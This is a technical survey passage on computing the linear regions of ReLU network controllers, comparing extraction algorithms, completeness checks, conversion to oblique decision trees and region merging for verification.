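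The algorithm does this for every pair $(P, Q)$ and drops the empty results. In network B, the first layer divides the line into two half-lines. The second layer divides the plane of its inputs $(a_1, a_2)$ into three strips, with boundaries at $a_1 - a_2 = \pm 1$. Two of the six pairs give empty results because $a_1 - a_2$ cannot be below $-1$ where $v \ge 0$, or above 1 where $v \le 0$. The other four pairs give the four regions.

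For randomly generated networks, García Soto and Prabhakar report these results, where the bound is two to the power of the number of neurons:

| Layers | Largest width | Bound | Regions | Converting layers (s) | Composing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.05 million | 205 | 0.019 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.39 million | 10 | 0.015 | 0.53 |
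| 5 | 7 | 33.6 million | 6,519 | 0.021 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 7 | 268 million | 12,787 | 0.022 | 138.0 |

Composition takes nearly all the time. García Soto and Prabhakar conclude that the total time increases with the number of regions, but other factors matter too, since in the table the network with 205 regions took two-thirds as long as the one with 6,519. The number of pairs the program has to try, including empty ones, probably explains part of this.

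Wide inner layers are a more serious limitation. A layer of $m$ neurons that receives $m$ inputs generally has all $2^m$ patterns over its whole input space, however few states the controller has. A layer of eight neurons therefore gives 256 polyhedra, and a layer of 32 gives 4.3 billion. Most of them contain only inputs that the earlier layers never produce. Splitting avoids these because it starts from the actual states. Composition is therefore practical only for narrow layers, such as those in the table.

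Layers without biases can also produce surplus entries. For the two-state example from the first section, García Soto and Prabhakar list eight regions, three of them with the same law, but the signs computed from the published weights give only five regions with an interior. The surplus may come from the quadrant where both hidden neurons are off. Both neurons output zero there, and zero is a corner shared by all four polyhedra of the next layer. If these polyhedra include their boundaries, composition returns the quadrant once for each of them. Testing for an interior does not remove the copies, because the quadrant has an interior.

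The main advantage of composition is that adjacent layers can be combined in any order. With four layers, one computer can combine layers 1 and 2 while another combines 3 and 4. This balanced grouping also limits the work after retraining. If only layer 4 changes, one converts that layer again and repeats two compositions. If one had instead combined 3 with 4, then added 2, then 1, one would have to repeat all three. In general, García Soto and Prabhakar get a number of repeated compositions that grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of layers.

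The saving in time may be smaller, because every update repeats the final composition, which is often the most expensive. It also depends on which layer changes. Working from front to back is best if one expects to retrain only the last layer, since that takes a single new composition. If the output layer has no ReLU, as in networks A and B, retraining it does not change the regions, so with any of the methods it is enough to recompute $C$ and $d$ for each stored pattern.

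### Splitting edges instead of regions

Neighbouring regions share edges, so splitting regions one by one repeats work. With $n$ inputs, an edge inside the domain generally borders $2^{n-1}$ regions. If a new hyperplane cuts that edge, region splitting computes the same cut once for each of those regions, which means eight times with four inputs and 128 times with eight. Berzins avoids the repetition by storing only the corners and edges of the partition.

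When a first-layer neuron's line crosses a square domain, the neuron's pre-activation has opposite signs at the two ends of each side the line cuts, so the signs at the four corners identify the cut sides. Linear interpolation gives the position of a new corner on each cut side, and a new edge joins the two new corners. The method repeats this for every neuron in every layer. Interpolation remains exact in deeper layers because the pre-activation is affine along each existing edge.

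In more dimensions, the program must also find which new corners to join. Every two-dimensional face that the hyperplane cuts has exactly two cut edges, and the new edge connects the new corners on them. To identify the faces, Berzins records for each edge whether each neuron is positive, negative or zero there. Replacing one of the zeros with a plus or a minus gives the record of a face next to the edge. Both cut edges of a face produce the same face record, so the program can match them without comparing all pairs.

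On the domain $[-3, 3]$, network B starts with two corners and one edge. Neuron $a_1$ adds a corner at 0. The pre-activation of $c_1$ is 1 at $x = 0$ and $-1.1$ at $x = 3$, so its corner lies at $3 \cdot 1/2.1 = 10/7$. In the same way, $c_2$ adds a corner at $-10/7$. Neuron $a_2$ is exactly zero at the corner that $a_1$ added, which Berzins assumes never happens. The assumption holds for almost all weights, but a program for structured controllers would have to handle such cases separately.

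The steps are simple operations on large arrays, so they suit a graphics processor. On a consumer card, Berzins processed partitions with millions of corners and edges in seconds. In a comparison limited to networks with two inputs, the method was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, a region-splitting tool that ran on an ordinary processor. In principle the running time is proportional to the number of corners, but the published program is slightly slower because it matches faces by sorting.

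The method needs a bounded domain so that every edge has two ends. Berzins considers it impractical for more than eight inputs, even with small networks. A box in $n$ dimensions already has $2^n$ corners, while a simplex (the counterpart of a triangle) has only $n + 1$. The method also produces only edges, and assembling them into regions takes considerably more time and memory.

### Marching inside each layer

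Yarbrough and colleagues combine splitting and marching in a tool named Hyperlyve. It first marches through the regions that the first layer alone creates in a bounded domain. Each region becomes a separate task, in which Hyperlyve marches through the parts created by the second layer, and so on to the last layer. Parts of different parent regions never overlap, so many processors can work without a shared record of visited patterns. Crossing a facet is also simpler than in RPM because the earlier layers do not change within a task, so the crossing flips only the neurons whose boundaries coincide with the facet.

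After each crossing, the program computes the largest ball that fits in the new region and rejects the region if the ball's radius is below a tolerance. Otherwise, it finds all the region's facets and corners with Quickhull, a standard algorithm for convex hulls, instead of solving one linear program per neuron. Yarbrough and colleagues expect Quickhull to be faster when there are few inputs, and linear programs to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

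They compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, the tool of Gaines and Bi, which also moves from neighbour to neighbour. The limit was one hour per run:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM (s) | Relucent (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander controller | 8 | 2 of 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Lyapunov function, Lorenz system | 3 | 2 of 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
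| Shape of a rabbit | 3 | 3 of 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 6 of 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 2 | 7 of 8 to 256 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin controller | 8 | 2 of 256 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Hyperlyve extracted more than six million regions in 16 minutes, while Gaines and Bi's largest runs took up to twelve hours. According to Berzins, the mixed-integer method of Serra and colleagues took tens of hours on a digit classifier with about ten million regions.

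Yarbrough and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 150 times, which corresponds to the comparison with Relucent on the collision-avoidance network. RPM took 44 times as long as Hyperlyve on that network but was slightly faster than Hyperlyve on the lunar lander. The tests ran on a 64-core processor, so part of the advantage probably comes from parallel computing and would shrink on a laptop.

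The region counts apply only to the tested input sets. The lunar lander controller has 734 regions in its tested set and probably far more over the whole input space, so its extraction time is a poor guide to how long a larger domain would take.

The methods differ in what they require and how much of the result they can reuse:

| Method | Unbounded domain | Parallel work | After retraining one inner layer | Main weakness |
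|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | yes | across polyhedra | resume at that layer, if the earlier partition is stored | memory |
| RPM | yes | with a shared record of patterns | start again | coinciding boundaries |
| Composition | yes | across branches of the tree | redo that layer and the compositions that include it | wide inner layers |
| Edge subdivision | no | on a graphics processor | resume at that layer, if the earlier edges are stored | many inputs, coinciding boundaries |
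| Hyperlyve | no | across parent regions | resume at that layer, if the parent regions are stored | many inputs |

Stargalla and colleagues list further algorithms, including one by Masden that computes the regions together with all their lower-dimensional faces. For a controller with up to about eight inputs and a bounded operating range, marching inside each layer is currently the most promising choice. For a few hundred regions, any of the methods is fast enough, and handling coinciding boundaries correctly matters more than speed.

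### Checking that the list is complete

All these methods are complete in exact arithmetic, but a program can still lose regions through rounding or a coding error. A missing region is dangerous in a safety proof because the states in it go unchecked without warning.

On a bounded domain, the volumes of the regions should add up to the volume of the domain. For network B on $[-3, 3]$, the lengths are $11/7$, $10/7$, $10/7$ and $11/7$, which sum to 6. A smaller sum means regions are missing, and a larger one means some overlap. In the two-state example on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the quadrant with both hidden neurons off has area 1, so listing it twice would give a total of 5 instead of 4. However, a gap and an overlap of equal size would cancel, and a very thin missing region can be lost in rounding error. Computing volumes also becomes slow with many inputs.

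A stricter check, facet matching, confirms that every facet inside the domain belongs to exactly two listed regions, one on each side. If this holds for a non-empty list, no region is missing. If one were missing, we could draw a straight line from a listed region to a point in the missing one, shifting it slightly if it met a corner or an edge. The line would leave the listed regions for the last time through a facet with no listed region on its other side, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires a convex domain and exact arithmetic.

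Gaines and Bi show that, for generic weights, the two patterns at a facet differ in exactly one entry, which makes the partner easy to look up. But in network B, the regions on either side of $x = 0$ differ in two entries. A program that looks only for single flips would report a gap there, so it should compare the facets themselves. Marching does much of this check as it runs, because it looks for a neighbour behind every facet. If the region behind a supposed facet is empty, either the facet was redundant, the program flipped the wrong neurons, or the region is too thin for the tolerance. These cases are worth recording.

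For generic weights, counting each region's neighbours is a quick way to check the extraction. Besides the average of at most $2n$ facets per region, Gaines and Bi prove that every region has at least $n$ neighbours if the first layer has at least $n$ neurons. Both bounds apply to the whole input space, without the extra faces that a bounded domain adds. A higher average suggests that redundant inequalities remain in the list, and a region with too few neighbours suggests that the program removed a real facet. Before using a new program on a controller, one can also test it on a network with two inputs and one random hidden layer of 32 neurons, where it should find exactly 529 regions.

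Finally, one can draw random states from the domain, find the listed region containing each, and compare the output of its law with that of the original network. Running the network itself matters because the extraction code could repeat its own errors. A state outside every listed region reveals a gap, and a different output reveals a wrong law or boundary. If a million independent random states show no error, one can be 95 percent confident that less than about three millionths of the domain's volume is faulty. This does not prove that the list is complete, and a region small enough to escape the sample can still contain an unsafe state.

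Berzins uses a similar test at each corner, checking that every neuron whose boundary passes through the corner has a pre-activation of zero there. In his experiments, the largest deviation was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the domain. He describes the test as necessary but not sufficient, since it examines only the corners the program has found.

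## Unfolding the network into an oblique decision tree

Region subdivision cuts polyhedra neuron by neuron and keeps only the final polyhedra. If the program also stores each cut and links each polyhedron it cuts to the two resulting parts, it produces an oblique decision tree. *Unfolding* builds this tree directly from the network's weights.

### The construction

Put the hidden neurons in order, layer by layer. The root of the tree tests the first neuron, both of its children test the second, and so on down to the last neuron. At a node for neuron $j$ of layer $i$, the path from the root has already settled which neurons of the earlier layers are on, and this determines the masks $\Lambda_1, \dots, \Lambda_{i-1}$. The recursion from the first section then gives the neuron's pre-activation as an affine function of the state, and the node tests

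$$(G_i x + g_i)_j > 0.$$

The neuron is on in the "yes" branch and off in the "no" branch. Row $j$ of $G_i$ holds the neuron's *effective weights*, which are its weights rewritten in terms of the original inputs for this path. After the last neuron, the path determines every mask, and the leaf stores the law $u = Cx + d$.

The same neuron can have different tests on different paths. In network B, the second-layer neuron $c_1$ has the pre-activation $a_1 - a_2 + 1$, where $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ and $v = -0.7x$. Its test depends on the path as follows:

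| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ | Test for $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $v$ | $-0.7x + 1 > 0$ |
| off | on | $v$ | $-0.7x + 1 > 0$ |
| on | on | $2v$ | $-1.4x + 1 > 0$ |
| off | off | $0$ | $1 > 0$ |

No state turns both $a_1$ and $a_2$ on, but the bare construction creates that branch anyway.

### Proof that the tree equals the network

Induction over the layers shows that, for every state $x$ and every hidden layer $i$, the path of $x$ through the tests of layers $1$ to $i$ produces the same masks as the network, and therefore $z_i = \Lambda_i(G_i x + g_i)$.

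For the first layer, $G_1 x + g_1 = W_1 x + b_1 = p_1$. The tests examine the true pre-activations, so the mask is correct and $z_1 = \Lambda_1 p_1$. Now suppose the claim holds for layer $i$. The network computes

$$p_{i+1} = W_{i+1} z_i + b_{i+1} = W_{i+1}\Lambda_i G_i x + W_{i+1}\Lambda_i g_i + b_{i+1} = G_{i+1}x + g_{i+1}.$$

The tests for layer $i+1$ therefore also use the true pre-activations, and the claim holds for that layer too. At the leaf, the same calculation with the output weights gives $u = W_L z_{L-1} + b_L = Cx + d$.

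A pre-activation of exactly zero fails the test, so the tree treats the neuron as off. This is harmless because the neuron outputs zero either way. Every state reaches exactly one leaf, so a tree, unlike a list of closed regions, needs no extra rule for states on a boundary.

### The tree of network B

With four neurons, the full tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. The root tests $a_1$, that is, whether $-0.7x > 0$, which is true when the state $x$ is negative.

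For $x < 0$, the test $0.7x > 0$ for $a_2$ always fails and the test $-0.7x + 1 > 0$ for $c_1$ always passes, so only the test $-0.7x - 1 > 0$ for $c_2$ still has two possible outcomes. If it passes, the state lies below $-10/7$ and the leaf holds $u = 1$. If it fails, the leaf holds $u = -0.7x$.

For $x > 0$, the test for $a_2$ always passes and the test for $c_2$ always fails, but the test for $c_1$ can do either. If it passes, $x < 10/7$ and the leaf holds $u = -0.7x$. Otherwise, the leaf holds $u = -1$.

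That leaves three tests and four leaves. The remaining state, $x = 0$, fails the tests for both $a_1$ and $a_2$ and, strictly speaking, has its own leaf, with pattern 0010 and output 0. A program that discards sets without an interior removes this leaf and sends $x = 0$ along the branch for positive states, where the law $u = -0.7x$ also gives 0. If a ReLU network's outputs are continuous, removing such leaves does not change them, provided that the program sends each affected state to a region that touches it.

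### Removing impossible branches

Each neuron doubles the number of branches, so a full tree for $N$ neurons has $2^N$ leaves, or about 4.3 billion for 32 neurons. If those 32 neurons form one hidden layer and the controller has two inputs, at most 529 of the leaves contain any states.

To avoid this, the program tests each branch before building it. It adds the new neuron's inequality for the "yes" branch, or its reverse for the "no" branch, to the inequalities on the path, then uses the largest-ball test from the previous section, a linear program (LP), to check whether the resulting set is empty or flat. If only one branch is possible, the node needs no test and the program goes on to the next neuron. Removing the other branch preserves the proof because no state of the domain would have taken it.

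For one hidden layer in general position, one can count the LPs exactly. After $k$ neurons there are $R(k, n)$ non-empty polyhedra, where $R$ is the one-layer formula, and each needs two LPs for the next neuron. With 32 neurons and two inputs the total is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{31}\left(1 + k + \binom{k}{2}\right) = 2\,(32 + 496 + 4960) = 10{,}976.$$

The pruned tree has 529 leaves and 528 tests. Some of the LPs are unnecessary because if one branch of a non-empty node is empty, the other must contain all the node's states. For a network with several layers and $R$ regions, no level of the tree has more than $R$ nodes, so $2NR$ LPs are always enough.

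Pruning removes only impossible branches, so the tree still has as many leaves as the controller has regions, even if there are a billion.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the slopes of the network instead of its outputs. Inside each region, the derivative with respect to the inputs is constant. For network A, it is $0$, $-0.7$ and $0$ on the three intervals. A model that outputs a function of this derivative, called a *locally constant network*, is equivalent to an oblique tree with a constant at each leaf. Its output jumps at the region boundaries, so it is better suited to choosing between actions than to setting a motor torque.

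*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) converts ReLU classifiers into decision trees. Monke and colleagues describe two algorithms in that paper, an exact one and an approximate one that gives simpler trees. Aytekin extended the claim of equivalence to convolutional networks, with or without skip connections and normalisation. The extension works because these operations are affine once the signs are known. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer, and normalisation with fixed statistics only scales and shifts.

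Orfanos and Lelis (2023) wanted policies in the form of programs. Searching directly for a good program is difficult because a program's structure provides no gradient to follow, so they trained a ReLU network by ordinary reinforcement learning and then converted it into a program.

Monke and colleagues criticise earlier conversions for lacking a practical implementation or for gaps such as omitted bias terms. In network A, the biases set the clipping limits. Without them, both hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, so their difference is zero and the controller does nothing. Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), folds the biases into the weight matrices and allows any piecewise-linear activation function. If the function has $r$ linear parts, a node has $r$ branches instead of two. A HardTanh neuron, which clips its input to $[-1,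 1]$, has three linear parts, so one node with three leaves represents the whole control law in the running example.

RENTT also covers recurrent networks, which feed some of their outputs back as inputs at the next time step. The unfolding must treat each neuron separately at each step, so 10 neurons and 20 steps give a full tree with $2^{200}$ leaves. Each test involves the inputs from all steps up to that point.

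### Controllers that choose an action

Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning pick one action from a finite set, such as pushing left or right. The network scores each action, and the controller applies the one with the highest score, an operation called *argmax*. The output jumps where the highest-scoring action changes, and Chang and colleagues point out that such jumps amplify the errors of approximate reachability methods.

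Their algorithm builds the tree from the root down. At each node, let $D$ be the set of inputs that reach it. The algorithm applies the first rule that fits:

1. If a hidden neuron can be both on and off within $D$, the node tests that neuron. If there are several, it takes the earliest.
2. If no hidden neuron can switch within $D$ but two actions can each have the highest score, the node compares the scores of those two actions.
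3. If one action has the highest score throughout $D$, the node becomes a leaf with that action.

The algorithm solves linear programs to check whether each of these conditions holds. It follows the left branches until it reaches a leaf, then goes back to the nearest unfinished node. Chang and colleagues call the result a *soft* decision tree because each node passes its affine function through a sigmoid, $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$, and compares the value with 0.5. Since $\sigma(y) > 0.5$ exactly when $y > 0$, the tree makes the same hard decisions as an ordinary oblique tree.

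Their worked example has two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, one hidden neuron with pre-activation $x_1$, and three actions with the scores

$$s_1 = 0.001, \qquad s_2 = 0, \qquad s_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1).$$

The root tests whether the hidden neuron is active. For $x_1 \le 0$ the scores are $0.001$, $0$ and $0$, so action 1 wins and this branch ends in a leaf. For $x_1 > 0$ the third score is $x_1$, and the next node compares it with the first. Action 1 wins up to $x_1 = 0.001$, and action 3 wins above that. Action 2 never wins, so it has no leaf. The tree has two tests and three leaves, two of which hold action 1.

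At $x_1 = 0.001$ the scores of actions 1 and 3 are equal. The network breaks ties in favour of the lowest index, so it chooses action 1. The published test for this node is $\sigma(s_1 - s_3)$, which equals 0.5 at the tie. The tree treats 0.5 like the values below it and chooses action 3. This contradicts the theorem that the tree and the network are equal for all inputs. Subtracting the lower-numbered action's score from the higher-numbered action's score fixes this, because the test $s_3 - s_1 > 0$ passes only if action 3 scores strictly higher.

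A continuous control law gives the same output on a boundary whichever side the boundary is assigned to. With argmax, the two sides apply different actions, so a proof that covers every state must include the boundary with either the correct action or both actions.

### What "polynomial in the width" leaves out

Chang and colleagues bound the size of their tree. For $n$ inputs, $H$ hidden layers of widths $m_1, \dots, m_H$ and $q$ actions, the number of nodes is at most

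$$2^q \prod_{l=1}^{H} \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{m_l}{k}.$$

The product multiplies the one-layer formulas of all layers and is an upper bound on the number of regions. Within each region, at most $q - 1$ score comparisons follow, which produce at most $2^{q-1}$ leaves. A binary tree has fewer than twice as many nodes as leaves, which gives the factor $2^q$. For the worked example, the bound is $2^3 \cdot 2 = 16$ nodes, and the tree has five.

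If $n$, $H$ and $q$ are fixed, the bound is polynomial in the largest width $m$, growing like $m^{nH}$. Chang and colleagues contrast this with earlier constructions whose worst case is exponential in the width. The improvement comes from removing impossible branches, so the region bound would also limit any other unfolding that removes all of them.

As with region counts, the node bound is polynomial only in the width, and its exponent rises with the number of state variables and layers. In CartPole, one of the test problems, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The problem has four state variables and two actions. For two hidden layers of 8 neurons, the bound is $4 \cdot 163^2 = 106{,}276$ nodes. Doubling the width to 16 multiplies the bound by 238, to about 25 million. Adding a third layer of 8 neurons instead multiplies it by 163.

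The factor $2^q$ makes the bound on the number of leaves large for controllers with many actions. Two motors with five settings each have 25 combinations, so the bound is $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, leaves in each region. The true number is far smaller when there are few state variables. With two state variables, comparing all $25 \cdot 24/2 = 300$ pairs of actions gives at most 300 lines, which divide the plane into at most 45,151 parts.

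Chang and colleagues converted controllers for CartPole and for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. Every conversion took less than a minute. The trees were much smaller than full trees, and the relative saving increased with the number of layers. The trees for CartPole grew faster with network size than those for MountainCar, which has only two state variables. Using the trees sped up verification by a factor of up to 21 for MountainCar and up to 2 for CartPole.

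### Trees that contain only observed patterns

A tree meant to explain decisions about known data needs only the branches that the samples follow. It can be built by running the network on every sample, recording the activation patterns and constructing the paths for those patterns. The tree has at most as many leaves as there are samples, however many neurons the network has, and its construction needs no LPs.

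RENTT, too, is meant for explanation. Monke and colleagues used ReLU classifiers to compare its running time and memory use with those of an existing implementation of Nguyen and colleagues' method. They concluded that RENTT is efficient and scales well, but conceded that it may still be unable to handle larger networks and image data.

If a tree with missing branches keeps all its tests, every state with an observed activation pattern reaches the right leaf, so the tree agrees with the network throughout the region containing each sample. For other states, the tree may return no output or a wrong one.

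The running example shows how serious a wrong deletion can be. Suppose the samples for network B come from the trajectory that starts at $x = 2$ and continues through $1.4$, $0.7$ and $0.35$. These samples contain two patterns, 0100 and 0110, and no negative states. A program that deletes every test with only one observed outcome deletes the root test and keeps a single test at $x = 10/7$. At $x = -6$ the resulting tree applies $u = -0.7x = 4.2$, but the network outputs 1. With the tree in the closed loop, the state goes from $-6$ to $-3$ and converges to zero, whereas with the network it goes from $-6$ to $-6.2$ and keeps growing in magnitude. A stability proof based on the tree would therefore be wrong for the network, even though the two match at every sample.

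More samples reduce this risk but do not remove it, because a region can be too small for any sample to hit. A safer program keeps every test and marks each missing branch as unexplored. It can then use LPs to check whether each of those branches contains any states of the domain. If all of them are empty, the tree is complete and can support a proof. Otherwise, the program has to extend the tree in the nonempty branches, and doing this for the whole domain amounts to ordinary unfolding with pruning. Before using a conversion tool for verification, one should check whether it builds every possible branch or only those reached by a data set.

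### Sharing equal subtrees

A tree may contain the same subtree many times. *Typed affine decision structures* store each distinct subtree once and let several branches lead to it, so the result is a directed graph without cycles. "Typed" refers to the numbers of inputs and outputs, which have to match when one combines two structures.

In network B, the subtrees below "$a_1$ on, $a_2$ off" and "$a_1$ off, $a_2$ on" are identical before pruning. Both test $-0.7x + 1 > 0$ and then $-0.7x - 1 > 0$, with the same laws at the leaves. Once the program removes the branch where both neurons are on and the branch containing only $x = 0$, both outcomes of the root test lead to the same subtree. The root test is then unnecessary, and deleting it leaves the three-leaf tree of network A.

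The order of pruning and sharing matters. The earlier pruning of network B also removed impossible branches inside the two subtrees, which left them with different boundaries, one at $-10/7$ and the other at $10/7$. A program that prunes everything first can share only the leaf with $u = -0.7x$. If it looks for equal subtrees first, it finds more of them but has to keep branches that may be impossible, and their number can grow as fast as in the full tree.

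With generic weights, the tree has few identical subtrees to share. Hanin and Rolnick showed that most regions have distinct gradients, so most leaves hold different affine maps, and subtrees with different leaves cannot be equal. Sharing is more promising for controllers with a few actions, because thousands of leaves may hold the same action.

These structures also support arithmetic. To subtract one from another, a program attaches a copy of the second to each leaf of the first, subtracts the affine laws and removes branches that no input can reach. If every remaining leaf holds zero, as it does for networks A and B, the two networks compute the same function. If training changes the weight $-0.7$ in network A to $-0.69$, the original law minus the trained one is $-0.01x$ for $|x| \le 10/7$. The difference then shrinks in magnitude to zero at $|x| \approx 1.449$ and stays there. After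 retraining, an engineer can use this result to find the exact states where the old and new controllers differ and by how much. The size of the resulting structure can approach the product of the two region counts.

### Does a tree make the network interpretable?

Aytekin concludes from the equivalence that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the view of them as black boxes is obsolete. Monke and colleagues, who prove a similar equivalence, are more cautious. They name two obstacles to reading the tree, the tests that involve several inputs and the growing number of branches.

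Aytekin has a point about single decisions. The path from the root to a leaf is a complete and correct account of how the network produced its output, and the law at the leaf gives the output's response to a small change in the state. An engineer investigating an accident can use the path and the law to find which law was active and how far the state was from the nearest boundary. But a path for a controller with four inputs and 64 neurons can contain 64 tests with five numbers each, and the sums they compute may have no physical meaning. Removing redundant tests shortens the path. By the result of Gaines and Bi, at most eight tests matter in an average region.

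The tree is usually a worse description of the whole controller than the network is. Gaines and Bi counted about 624,000 regions on average in networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons. A controller of this shape with one output has 913 weights and biases. Its tree would have a similar number of leaves as regions and about as many tests, each with five numbers, or about 6.2 million numbers in total. That is too many for a person to read, and the 913 weights and biases already determine all of them.

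Monke and colleagues therefore reduce the tree to *feature importance*, a score for how strongly each input affects the output. They compute it for single decisions, for parts of the input space and for an entire data set. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate importance from how the output changes when the inputs change. When Monke and colleagues compared these methods with RENTT, the scores differed, and only RENTT's matched expectations in cases with a known correct answer. They acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that such comparisons may favour one's own method.

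The choice of meaning matters for controllers. In the outer regions of network A, the control law is constant, so its slope with respect to the state is zero. Under a score based only on this slope, the state would appear irrelevant at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. Yet the sign of the state determines which direction the motor pushes at full force. This information is in the tree's tests, so a score computed from the leaf alone omits it.

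Network A's tree, with two tests and three laws, is easy to understand. A controller with two states and a few dozen regions may still be readable if one plots the regions and labels each with its law. With four or more states, a complete plot is no longer possible, and the tree serves mainly as input for programs that check every leaf.

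## Merging regions and removing redundant boundaries

Network B's region list contains the law $u = -0.7x$ twice, once for $-10/7 \le x \le 0$ and once for $0 \le x \le 10/7$. Joining the two intervals removes the boundary at $x = 0$ and leaves the three pieces of network A. *Merging* applies this step to a whole list. Having fewer regions matters most for proofs that follow the closed loop over several time steps. Over ten steps, four regions allow up to $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ region sequences, while three allow up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

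### Why a boundary can leave the law unchanged

Suppose neuron $j$ of layer $i$ turns on at a boundary and no other neuron switches there. The neuron's output changes from zero to $(G_i x + g_i)_j$. Let $s$ be the factor by which the later layers multiply this output on its way to the control input, which is column $j$ of $W_L\Lambda_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots\Lambda_{i+1}W_{i+1}$. Crossing the boundary then changes the law by

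$$\Delta C = s\,(G_i)_j, \qquad \Delta d = s\,(g_i)_j.$$

The row $(G_i)_j$ cannot be zero, because the neuron would then have no boundary. The two regions therefore share a law exactly when $s = 0$.

If several neurons of one layer switch at the same boundary, their changes add up and may cancel. In network B, crossing $x = 0$ from left to right turns $a_1$ off, which raises $C$ by 0.7, and turns $a_2$ on, which lowers $C$ by 0.7, so the two changes cancel.

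Explicit MPC laws have many such boundaries for a different reason. *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets with common optimal feedback laws* (2020) shows that part of the active set can determine the feedback law, so all regions that share that part have the same law. In the running example with horizon two, merging reduces the five regions to three, because the two extra boundaries affect only the second input, which the controller never applies.

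### Testing whether a union is convex

A merging program first groups regions that have the same affine law. The tolerance for treating two computed laws as equal depends on rounding error. Within each group, the program looks for regions whose union is also a polyhedron, which requires the union to be convex.

*Convexity recognition of the union of polyhedra* (Bemporad, Fukuda and Torrisi, 2001) gives a test for whether the union of two polyhedra $P$ and $Q$ is convex. The test discards every facet-defining inequality of $P$ or $Q$ that does not hold on both polyhedra. The remaining inequalities define the *envelope*, and the union is convex exactly when it equals the envelope. A point in the envelope but outside both polyhedra must violate a discarded inequality of $P$ and a discarded inequality of $Q$. For each such pair, a linear program can decide whether the envelope contains a point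 that violates both.

For the middle regions of network B, the kept inequalities are $x \ge -10/7$ and $x \le 10/7$, and the discarded ones are $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$. Every number satisfies at least one of the discarded inequalities, so the union is the interval $[-10/7, 10/7]$.

With one state, two intervals that touch always pass. With two states the test can fail, as it does for the function $\max(-x_2, \min(0, -x_1))$ from the first section. The law $-x_2$ holds on

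$$P = \{x_1 \le 0,\; x_2 \le 0\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q = \{x_1 \ge 0,\; x_2 \le x_1\}.$$

None of the four inequalities holds on both sets, so the envelope is the whole plane. The point $(1, 2)$ violates $x_1 \le 0$ and $x_2 \le x_1$, so it belongs to neither set, and the affine law there is $-x_1$. The program therefore has to keep $P$ and $Q$ as separate regions or divide their union differently.

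*A case when the union of polytopes is convex* (2004) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the union of more than two polyhedra to be convex. However, Elbassioni and Tiwary proved in *On a Cone Covering Problem* that deciding whether a given set of polytopes has a convex union is coNP-complete, so probably no test is fast in every case.

Most programs can avoid the question by greedily joining pairs of regions whose union is convex until no such pair remains. The result depends on the order of the merges. For example, suppose a square is divided into a $3 \times 3$ grid, with the same law in all nine cells. A program might join the bottom-left cell to the bottom-middle one, the bottom-right to the middle-right, the top-right to the top-middle, and the top-left to the middle-left. This leaves four rectangles around the centre cell, like the arms of a windmill. No two of these five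 regions have a convex union, so the program stops, even though the whole square could be a single region.

### Optimal merging

*Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements* (Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, 2004) looks for the smallest number of polyhedra that can represent the same map. The method extends every facet to a full hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the space into *cells*. A string of plus and minus signs records which side of each hyperplane a cell lies on. Two cells have a convex union exactly when their strings differ in one entry, so the algorithm can test for convexity by comparing strings instead of solving linear programs.

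The boundaries in the two-state example extend to the lines $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = x_1$, which form six cells:

| $x_1 > 0$ | $x_2 > 0$ | $x_2 > x_1$ | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | − | $-x_2$ |
| + | + | + | $-x_1$ |
| − | + | + | $0$ |
| − | − | + | $-x_2$ |
| − | − | − | $-x_2$ |
| + | − | − | $-x_2$ |

To merge the four cells with the law $-x_2$, the algorithm of Geyer and colleagues starts with the cells' envelope. An envelope that contains no cells with other laws is a merged polyhedron. This one does contain such cells, so the algorithm cuts it along one of the lines and repeats the procedure on each side. Cutting along $x_2 = 0$ puts three of the four cells below the line, where no other law occurs, and leaves one above. The result is two polyhedra, $\{x_2 \le 0\}$ and $\{0 \le x_2 \le x_1\}$. The algorithm is a *branch-and-bound* search, so it also tries the other lines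 as first cuts and abandons any attempt that already needs as many polyhedra as the best solution so far.

The search returns more polyhedra than necessary if the only best division of a set is a windmill, because each cut runs right across the current envelope and no series of such cuts produces a windmill. Such sets are probably rare, but they are exceptions to Geyer and colleagues' claim that the search always finds the minimum for disjoint polyhedra made of whole cells. Geyer and colleagues also note that cuts that follow none of the original facets could sometimes reduce the number further, though they had not met such a case in applications.

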